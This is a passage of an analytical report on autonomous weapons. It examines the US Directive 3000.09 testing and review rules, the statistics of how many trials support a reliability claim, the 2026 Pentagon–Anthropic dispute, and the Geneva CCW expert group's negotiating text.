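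This clause mainly supports responsibility, because it requires a human decision behind every use. Its looseness is defensible, since the crew of a ship under missile attack has no time to approve each interception separately. But that looseness also makes the clause very hard to violate, or at least makes a violation hard to prove.

Several more specific clauses in the directive are meant to help operators and others understand the system. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. According to the directive, one way to meet the first requirement is to indicate clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The director who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in April 2003 needed this information. Technologies and data sources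 must also be explainable by "relevant personnel", who could be engineers, so an operator does not have to be able to explain a neural network.

The armed services must certify that operators have trained in what the system does, and periodically review the training so that operators and commanders understand the system's capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions. A certificate may show only that an operator finished a course, and the RAF board called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained". The directive sets no standard for how well an operator must predict what the weapon will do. In Bowers and colleagues' experiment, people who had read a six-page description of an agent still scored little better than guessing when asked what it would do. A service could give its crews a similar test, using situations they had not seen in training, and withhold the certificate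 from those who fail.

For predictability, the weapon must function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise break off or get more input from the operator. For a weapon with learned control, the time and area limits are easier to enforce than the first requirement because they can be checked with a clock and a map without knowing the weights, much as run-time assurance checks an altitude floor.

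The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Senior commanders may use them only in ways consistent with their testing, certification and operator training, so an officer who sends a weapon outside its operating envelope breaks a written rule whether or not anyone is hurt. But the directive does not specify who is accountable if everyone complies and the weapon still kills a bystander. It repeats the department's general principle that its personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop and use, but does not assign that responsibility to a particular post.

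### Senior review and the waiver

Under the directive, the officials who conduct the senior review are the nearest thing to a named responsible person. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The second group must verify, among other things, that the tests were realistic, that lawyers have completed their review, and that somebody is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way forces use the weapon. After an accident, investigators could at least ask these officials what they had seen before they approved the weapon.

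The main exemption from this review is for systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise these systems, and they must select equipment, not people, as targets. Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles would presumably qualify, so the three officials might never review a new system of the type that killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Such a system would still have to meet the requirements on testing and training.

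The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. As worded, the waiver covers the review and its checklist but not the separate sections on testing, interfaces and training. Congress must be notified of any waiver, and until the end of 2029 it also receives a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The public learns far less. When DefenseScoop sought details for *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

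### How many trials are enough

The directive requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" in a weapon but doesn't attach a number to the phrase. Testers can calculate one with elementary statistics, at least for a weapon that doesn't change during testing.

Suppose the Navy wants the trained boat to complete at least 99 per cent of its runs without a collision. If the boat's true success rate is R and each run is independent of the others, the chance of n runs in a row without a collision is Rⁿ. A boat that only just reaches 99 per cent would get through 100 runs without a collision 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so 100 clean runs are weak evidence that it is any better than that. The testers need enough runs that a boat worse than 99 per cent would rarely get through them all. If "rarely" means no more than 5 per cent of the time, they need

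0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

They need 299 runs without a failure. Engineers would say that this result supports 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a boat below that standard would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the boat has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the standard, because that would also depend on how reliable such boats usually are.

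For 99.9 per cent, the same calculation gives 2,995 runs. At ten runs a week, 299 runs take about seven months and 2,995 take nearly six years. If the testers are willing to tolerate one collision, they need 473 runs instead of 299 to support 99 per cent.

By the same reasoning, 21 test flights without a failure would support a reliability of only about 87 per cent. The X-62A's 21 flights could not support even that figure, because the engineers kept changing the agents between flights.

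The runs also have to be independent. A deterministic controller that starts from the same place with the same inputs will do the same thing 299 times, and the testers will have learned about only one case. Runs that share only some conditions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Suppose the testers make ten runs a day for 30 days, and the runs on any one day share the same wind, light and sea. If the correlation between runs on the same day is 0.5, a standard correction divides the 300 runs by 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. This leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent runs, which support about 95 per cent reliability. The testers would do better to spread the runs over more days and harbours, even if that meant making fewer runs.

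Even a perfect count supports only technical predictability, and the sailor beside the boat may still be unable to anticipate its next turn.

### Missions unlike the trials

The calculation also assumes that the runs are representative, meaning that conditions occur about as often in the trials as they will in service. This assumption fails under distribution shift.

Suppose the boat succeeds in 98 per cent of missions in conditions like those of the tests, and in 80 per cent of missions in new ones. If 30 per cent of its missions are new, its overall success rate is

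0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 80% = 68.6% + 24% = 92.6%.

The boat now fails in 7.4 of every 100 missions, nearly four times the rate of 2 per 100 in the test report, although the boat itself has not changed. Six of those 7.4 failures happen in the new conditions. To keep overall success at 97 per cent, the Navy would have to limit missions in the new conditions to about one in eighteen.

The 92.6 per cent figure is useful to whoever decides how many boats to buy. A commander facing fog in the strait needs the 80 per cent figure but probably won't have it, because fog would no longer be a new condition if the testers had measured performance in it. The commander can have a list of the conditions in the trials, with a warning that the 98 per cent figure applies only to those.

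An enemy makes this worse because he can choose the conditions. The people of Zaporizhzhia who prop plastic sheeting around propane tanks are trying to give the drone's model new conditions on every mission. If they find something that fools it nine times in ten, the drone's average performance on earlier missions won't predict how it performs on the next. The directive requires tests against enemies who take realistic countermeasures, but testers can use only the countermeasures they think of.

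### What an update does to the count

Suppose version 12 of the boat's software has completed its 299 runs, and the supplier then retrains it on pictures of wooden dinghies in fog. The resulting version 13 is probably better with dinghies, but it may have become worse at something else. Strictly, none of the 299 runs count as tests of version 13.

Testers can still use some of the old evidence. They can replay the earlier situations in a simulator to check that version 13 still passes, which is inexpensive and catches obvious damage. This is weaker evidence than new trials, particularly if the supplier added the old test cases to the training data, since the boat may then have learned those cases and little else. Testers could also count each old run as a fraction of a new one. At one fifth, the 299 old runs count as about 60, and version 13 needs 239 more. But testers have no formula for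 choosing the fraction, because it depends on how similar the two versions are, which is what they are trying to find out.

Frequent releases can leave too little time to test each version. If a supplier updates the boat every fortnight, there is time for only 20 runs at ten a week, and 20 clean runs support a reliability of only 86 per cent. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a substandard version will pass by luck. Suppose the supplier submits 20 versions, each of which fails in 1.5 per cent of runs and so falls short of the standard. Each has about a 1 per cent chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 20 per cent. An official who sees only the successful test will think the evidence is much stronger than it is, so the record has to include the versions that failed.

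The directive requires "appropriate" further testing of changes made after initial operational testing, to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse. Each new or revised "operating state" needs additional tests. The Congressional Research Service takes this to include changes that result from machine learning. That reading is sensible but open to dispute, because the directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system. The boat's states might be transit, search, attack and stopped. Retraining can change when the boat goes from search to attack without adding a state. A supplier could say that no new state exists, and a tester could reply that the weights are part of the system's status.

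Even on the broader reading, showing that the critical safety features still work is a lower standard than showing that the boat is still 99 per cent reliable, because the stop command may work perfectly after the boat has become less accurate at assessing dinghies.

A new senior review is required only if the algorithms, missions, targets, environments or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. One night's retraining would probably not meet this test, so a system retrained every night might become a very different weapon after a hundred nights without any single change requiring a new review by the three officials.

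The directive also requires testers to show, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a good requirement because a known fault should not stay in service for months. But each quick correction produces a version with almost no test record, and the directive gives no rule for choosing between a known fault and a barely tested repair. Often the best option would be to restrict the weapon to easier conditions until the new version has been tested.

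### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires it to review the text every year. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires rigorous testing, and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It usefully distinguishes reliability, which means performing without failure under given conditions, from robustness, which means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including conditions the system was not intended for. For the boat, the 98 per cent would describe its reliability and the 80 per cent its robustness.

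A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) doubted that the department had analysed the risks well enough to rewrite the rules in 90 days. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and whether the group then in charge of autonomous warfare had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would expel American forces. Average failure rates do not capture this danger. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, which first reported the letter, notes that he wanted answers by 26 June.

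The 90 days ran out on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a text without releasing it. The law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, so some members may know more than the public. Until a new text is published, the public cannot tell whether the testing clauses remain.

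Outside experts have mostly argued over definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing ones. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes further and proposes treating a whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The definition would then cover software that is now excluded because each part only advises someone or passes on data. Testers would also have much more to test, since a chain can fail where its parts connect even if each works well separately, as seems to have happened with the Navy's boats.

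### The case for faster fielding

The argument for speed starts with the war in Ukraine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said drone warfare there had caught the United States "flat-footed". He put the American stockpile at about 500,000 drones, while Ukraine estimates it will build eight to ten million this year, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. Hegseth argued in September that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

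Waiting for test results can also lead to deaths. Suppose enemy drones kill two soldiers a month at a base, and a new automatic interceptor would save one of them. Over seven months of trials, about seven soldiers would die whom the interceptor would have saved. Suppose also that the interceptor would fire 20 times a month, and that each wrong shot would kill one friendly person. It would do more good than harm as long as fewer than one shot in 20 was wrong. To support 95 per cent reliability, the testers need only 59 trials without an error, which would take about six weeks at ten a week. A commander who insisted on 299 would be demanding far more evidence than the decision requires, but one who skipped testing would not know whether the error rate was below one in 20.

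Hegseth applied similar reasoning to defences against drones in a memorandum of 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and officials can grant interim approvals when testing indicates a low or manageable risk. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This last rule saves much pointless work on a radar or a gun. It is harder to apply to a learned component, because finding out whether retraining has created a new risk requires testing the new version.

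The argument from delay is strongest when the weapon protects the same soldiers who bear the risk of an error. It is much weaker for a drone that searches for targets over a foreign city, because the people below would gain nothing from its being deployed sooner.

### Who does the testing

The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people who develop and buy them. The director oversees test standards, approves the operational test plans of the largest programmes, and decides what further tests a changed system needs. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46. He said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

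Halving the office does not halve the amount of testing, because the services run most of the trials. But learned systems increase the office's share of the work, because someone must decide how much to retest after every significant update. If nobody independent has time to do this, the decision will fall to the programme's managers, who want to release the update.

Other parts of the oversight system were already weak. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the military services' test policies generally followed leading practices no further than department-wide policy did, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). A separate GAO report of October 2026 covered the Pentagon's responsible-AI division, which helps programmes apply the department's principles and is not part of the test office.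 The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and the department had yet to finish 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible-AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

GAO also surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The projects included tools for surveillance and decision-making, and some were at an early stage, so this does not prove that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. Still, a force would rely on monitoring to discover that 30 per cent of its missions were now new ones.

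Hegseth wants to put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have an initial capability by 1 October. The command is still only a concept, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it himself, but some of the budget and buying powers that Hegseth described may require legislation.

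A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority. A single command could learn from every unit's failures and spread the lessons quickly. But it would also test weapons that its own leaders had promised to deliver, and the independent office exists to counter that conflict of interest. In mid-November negotiators had not settled whether to keep the provision in the final bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The bill expires if Congress does not pass it by 3 January.

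### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and its supplier Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, fell out over who decides whether a model is fit for an autonomous weapon. Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms for military customers but refused to allow Claude's use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In January the Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 27 February it rejected Anthropic's limits, and then labelled the company a threat to national security.

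Anthropic's argument about weapons mainly concerned reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but said that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*). A developer knows things that a customer doesn't, such as how the model fails in its own tests. Its refusal to sell is also more credible than an ordinary sales claim because it loses money by refusing, although a company that advertises its caution may also gain from refusing.

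The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide how the country fights, within the law, because a company answers to its owners and soldiers could die if it withdrew a model during an operation. NSPM-11 later turned this concern into policy, with an order to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon can also point to its own test process. Michael insists that there must be "appropriate human judgment at every level".

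Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon can settle the question of reliability alone. A success rate applies only to a particular model doing a particular task in particular conditions. The Pentagon therefore cannot infer from Claude's success at summarising intelligence that it could pick out a tank, and Anthropic cannot establish that Claude would fail in every possible weapon. Trials would be needed, and the 2023 directive makes the government responsible for running them and leaves the decision to the three senior officials. A supplier's warning that its model is unfit ought to count as evidence in their review, and a good contract would require the supplier to give one.

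Permitting "any lawful use" does not settle whether a weapon is reliable either, because a lawful weapon can still be unreliable. The directive treats these separately, with a legal review for lawfulness and testing for performance. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes further than the evidence, since a buyer can refuse a supplier's veto and still test properly. But the fear would be harder to dismiss if the revised directive weakened the tests, because a supplier's refusal might then be one of the few checks left.

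Anthropic sued in March 2026. That month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures against the company, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different statute while it considered the case. Both interim rulings concerned whether the government had treated the company lawfully, not whether Claude could safely select a target. Later in the year Michael still called Anthropic a national security risk, and the Pentagon still left the company out of its AI plans while using models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

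## The Geneva text on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 binds only American forces, and a president can order it rewritten in 90 days. Rules for several countries' forces require an agreement between states. The main attempt to reach one is being made by a group of government experts that has met in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026 the group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, several of which concern what people must be able to anticipate and understand about a weapon before they use it.

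### A group that works by consensus

States adopted the convention in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. They add a protocol for each kind of weapon. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among those covered so far. Autonomous weapons have no protocol. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties decided to set up the expert group in 2016. In 2023 they asked it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to set out what the rules might contain without deciding whether they would be binding.

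Government delegations make the decisions. The Red Cross, universities and campaign groups may speak but cannot block anything. The last session opened on 31 August 2026, a week after The New York Times reported the Zaporizhzhia strike, and Russia warned that its consent to these observers' presence would lapse if any of them accused a state. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the warning in transcripts made by speech recognition. The transcripts contain obvious errors, such as "power 25" for "para 25", so they are more reliable for a delegation's position than for its exact words.

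Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block an agreement (Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). In *Lowest Common Denominator*, Geith (2026) studied the bargaining with a new dataset and found that several great powers consistently oppose new rules and that weaker states respond by forming coalitions. Together, these tendencies hinder the trading of concessions that usually brings parties closer under a consensus rule.

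The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. No part of it counted as agreed until the whole text was agreed.

### What the December 2025 draft asks of users

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), dated 18 December, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the target parameters, so the Molniya would be covered. The description does not mention learning, so it includes Patriot in automatic mode but excludes a learned helm on a boat whose crew picks every target.

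The most important clause for predictability prohibits using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. A commander can often anticipate a weapon's effects without knowing what it will do next. If he sends a drone against a lone warship far out at sea, he may not know which way it will approach or which part of the hull it will hit, but he knows that nobody else is near. The clause therefore requires much less than operational predictability, and it would not help a pilot flying beside the drone.

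The word "limited" matters too. Someone who predicts, as Kokhanovskyy does, that everything in an area will be dead has anticipated the effects but has not limited them to lawful targets.

States disagreed over how well users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects. On 1 September 2026, Singapore told the group that the legal standard is based on expected effects and does not require perfect prediction, according to the UN transcript. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects, which does not necessarily mean controlling the weapon itself. The two positions are close, and most of the difficulty is in deciding how good the evidence for an expectation has to be.

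The December draft suggests that states limit the effects of these weapons by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. An army can apply most of these restrictions, like the US directive's time and area limits, without understanding the system's weights. The limit on engagements was gone from the text by September, and the ICRC and several states wanted it restored. It matters a great deal for a battery with a dozen missiles, though not for a drone with one warhead.

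Under another clause, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would stop a drone from extending its own search area or adding lorries to its list of targets, but it may not stop the learning that worries Scherer. Suppose the parameters are "tanks, in this valley, until four o'clock", and the model updates itself in flight until it labels tractors as tanks. A state could argue that it had complied, because the area, the deadline and the word "tanks" had not changed.

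The draft comes closest to addressing what users know in a clause that says states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations in its expected use, and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. It calls for testing, including realistic simulations, and training for operators and the chain of command. It also calls for understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias. All of these measures would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, but the draft does not specify how to check that a crew has understood.

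Under the draft, states and individuals remain accountable for their decisions about these weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This applies throughout a weapon's life cycle, so it also covers the people who develop and buy it. The clause prevents anyone from escaping responsibility by blaming the drone. It does not solve Matthias's problem, because he never proposed to blame the machine. The problem remains when everyone has taken proper care, since each person is then accountable for a decision that was not wrong.

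States must also ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of command and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. The draft doesn't require them to publish what they find.

### Legal review, updates and trade secrets

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires the many states party to the protocol to determine whether the use of a new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can therefore attach conditions. For example, they might approve an anti-ship drone for the open sea but reject it for a strait full of ferries.

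According to the UN transcript, Ukraine told the group on 2 September that some non-party states have effective weapons reviews, while some parties to the protocol have none. The December draft uses almost the same words as Article 36 but says only that states "should" conduct reviews, in addition to their legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked in *Box IV* (2026) for the reference to existing legal obligations to be removed, because it wants the whole text to become binding.

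Under the text, states should also review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This wording suits retraining better than the US directive's phrase "operating state" because it depends on what the change does. In September the draft used "substantial", but the UK and Mozambique preferred "material" and the chair adopted it. With either word, an army has to test the retrained model to know whether the clause applies.

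The draft encourages states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". This allowance for commercial secrecy lets one government keep a supplier's secrets from another, but it does not give the supplier a right to withhold them from its own customer.

No clause in the text requires the supplier to give its customer's lawyers the training data. On 4 September, according to the UN transcript, Türkiye said for the record that nobody should read the final report as requiring anyone to share source code or training data sets. A reviewer who needs to know whether the training images included snow will depend on the purchase contract, as the US Navy does with its boats.

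### A frozen classifier in unfamiliar terrain

A hypothetical drone has a frozen classifier that learned to recognise tanks from pictures of green farmland. In trials over farmland, it mistook about one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a tank. An army wants to send it to a dry mountain valley, where nobody has tested it. The valley holds eight tanks and about 40 lorries carrying water and livestock. The drone has one warhead, and its operators have limited it to this valley and to 20 minutes.

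If the drone looks at each lorry once and the farmland error rate still holds, the chance that it takes at least one of them for a tank is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 4%.

If rock and dust raise the error rate to one in 20, the chance is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

Both figures depend on the errors being independent. The commander does not know which figure is more accurate, because no one has measured the error rate in mountains.

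Whether the prohibition applies depends on how precisely the operator must anticipate the effects. He can anticipate a single explosion somewhere in the valley within 20 minutes, but not whether it will destroy a tank or a civilian lorry with a driver in it. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish between the two, so the better reading is that he must be able to anticipate which it will hit, and this would prohibit the launch. If the valley held only tanks and enemy supply trucks, the same drone with the same unknown error rate might be lawful to use, since its mistakes would also hit military targets.

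The clause on real-time learning does not apply, because the drone learns nothing in flight. Its performance changes only because the valley looks different from the farmland. The clause on modifications does not apply either, since nobody has modified the drone. If the army retrained the classifier on pictures of mountains, it should have the new version reviewed. It avoids that review by sending the old version, although the old version is probably more dangerous in the valley. Reviewers could prevent this by approving the drone only for farmland.

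The clause on understanding fits the case best. Once the army expects to use the drone in mountains, it should test the drone there, or at least in a realistic simulation, and tell the crew about its limitations. A crew that knew the classifier had not been trained on mountain terrain could object before the launch. But the clause uses only the word "should", and the firm prohibition covers only the use of the weapon. An army could neglect the tests for years and not break the prohibition until it launched the drone.

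During 2026 the chair changed the wording on tests. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft as calling for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments", but the chair later removed "variable". Utrecht University, an observer, objected that states could then test in a narrow range of places unlike those where they would use the weapon, and proposed "representative and anticipated" environments instead. An army that had tested a weapon only over farmland before using it elsewhere could argue that it had met the chair's shorter wording, but it would clearly fail Utrecht's.

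If the drone hits a lorry, the draft makes the commander answerable for his decision to send the drone. Whether a court could convict him would depend on the same questions of intent and recklessness as in Zaporizhzhia.

### Four disputed words

Under the July draft, states were to ensure that a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions were "adequately predictable and reliable". The same paragraph called for traceability and explainability. By the September session, the draft no longer included "adequately". On 2 September, delegations argued over whether to restore it and whether to keep the other terms.

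Mexico wanted the text to include predictability, explainability and traceability as foundations for human control and accountability. Peru asked the chair to keep predictability and reliability and to mention explainability and traceability. Spain agreed with both countries. Ukraine, which has reportedly used autonomous weapons, thought the requirement was common sense because any responsible user wants a weapon to be reliable and predictable.

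Australia could accept the terms with a qualifier, noting that they have separate technical meanings. It said what matters is whether a system is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Singapore and Japan also wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently", following a French proposal, and the UK asked for "sufficiently".

A qualifier is reasonable because no trained model is completely predictable, and neither is an artillery shell. An absolute requirement would either prohibit every autonomous weapon or come to mean very little. But "adequately" sets no clear standard and leaves each state to judge its own weapons. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the paragraph required. A useful standard would at least depend on the setting, because an error rate that is acceptable on an empty range may be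 far too high over a city.

The UK's other objection was that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although engineers and governments use them widely. It was especially concerned about "traceable". Diplomats may take this to mean that investigators can trace an attack to the person who authorised it, whereas engineers usually mean that they can reconstruct a system's history, its data and the logic behind an output. The UK suggested referring only to explainability and specifying that a system should be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use.

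That would at least identify who the explanation is for. But it would be a poor substitute for predictability, because the explanations in Anderson and colleagues' experiment did not improve the students' predictions.

Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, disputed the suggestion that these ideas have no basis in the law. Although IHL contains no separate rule that weapons must be predictable, a commander cannot take precautions or weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage unless he can foresee the effects of an attack. The two institutions recommended putting the substance of each term into other paragraphs, so that it would remain in the text even if states could not agree on this paragraph.

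They also proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, to reconstruct how a weapon had functioned. This is more practical than the word "traceable" and does not require anyone to interpret the model's weights. Such a log could have settled what the Molniya's model did before the crash.

### What the group adopted

On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the UN transcript, he kept the paragraph with the disputed terms because many delegations cared about it, and added an explanation of what the terms meant in this context. He deleted a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

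A smaller change affects users more directly. States no longer had to ensure that people understood a weapon's use and effects, only that these "can be understood". The chair explained, correctly, that understanding is difficult to ensure. But the new wording doesn't specify who must be able to understand the weapon. It could be satisfied if an engineer at the factory can follow a correct description of the weapon, even if the crew has never seen that description.

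The group adopted its report late on 4 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements. The following week, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Neither the December draft nor the 3 September draft is therefore reliable evidence of the exact wording that states accepted.

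Hours before the adoption, the chair put on record the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended it for. On that reading, a Patriot battery would seem to count even while its crew keeps it in semi-automatic mode. The definition can exclude a weapon that attacks a particular formation chosen by the planners, but it covers one that chooses its own targets from a category, as the US directive does.

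In his summary for the preparatory meeting, the chair said that the measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The weaker phrase therefore appears to have stayed in the text. He did not mention the four disputed words, but his summary was too short to show whether they stayed too.

The agreed text also refers to "control and human judgment" instead of the December draft's "human judgement and control". Israel had objected that the earlier phrase suggested continuous human control of the weapon. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

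The report is not legally binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that each "must" refers only to duties a state already has under treaties it has joined.

### What the Red Cross wants to add

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but thought it needed further prohibitions, including a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. Such weapons would rely on a model to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which this would not create a significant risk of violations. The ban would cover the drones in the reported Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, which searched for soldiers.

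The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can stop being targets while a drone is on its way. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary service. Earlier versions of the rolling text included this restriction, but the chair's July draft left it out.

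The restriction would have made the Zaporizhzhia strike much easier to judge. A petrol station is not a military objective by nature, so sending an autonomous weapon to attack one would break the rule even if the station was fuelling army trucks. Investigators would not have needed to find out who the station's customers were or how the drone's model recognised a tank.

The ICRC's restriction would protect the lorry drivers in the mountain valley less, because the army there has already set its drone to attack only tanks. The classifier may still mistake a lorry for a tank. The restriction addresses targets whose status changes, while recognition errors have to be addressed through testing and limits on where people use the weapon.

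### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions. It also claimed that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control them. The United States has long argued in the group that existing law is adequate. On 3 September it said that the draft dealt well with both prohibitions and regulation, but that some passages still needed changes to state the law correctly. Türkiye opposed using the text as a step towards a binding instrument.

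Zaporizhzhia gives this view some support, because a state that ignored the existing rule against attacking civilian objects might ignore a new one too. Detailed rules can also become outdated, particularly if they depend on technical terms that engineers later use differently.

But under general rules, each commander must work out how much he needs to know about a trained model, and his superiors can accept almost any answer. States have added specific rules to general ones before. In 1995 they adopted the protocol on blinding lasers, although the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. A ban on a particular use is easier to teach and check than a duty to make the right judgement under pressure. This advantage is greater for learned control, because an outsider cannot tell from the weights whether the commander's expectations were reasonable.

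### The decision of November 2026

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. By August, over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 were just over half of the parties, but every party has to agree.

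The conference gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. RTS also reported that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. The group is to recommend the instrument's legal status, and it could still recommend a binding protocol.

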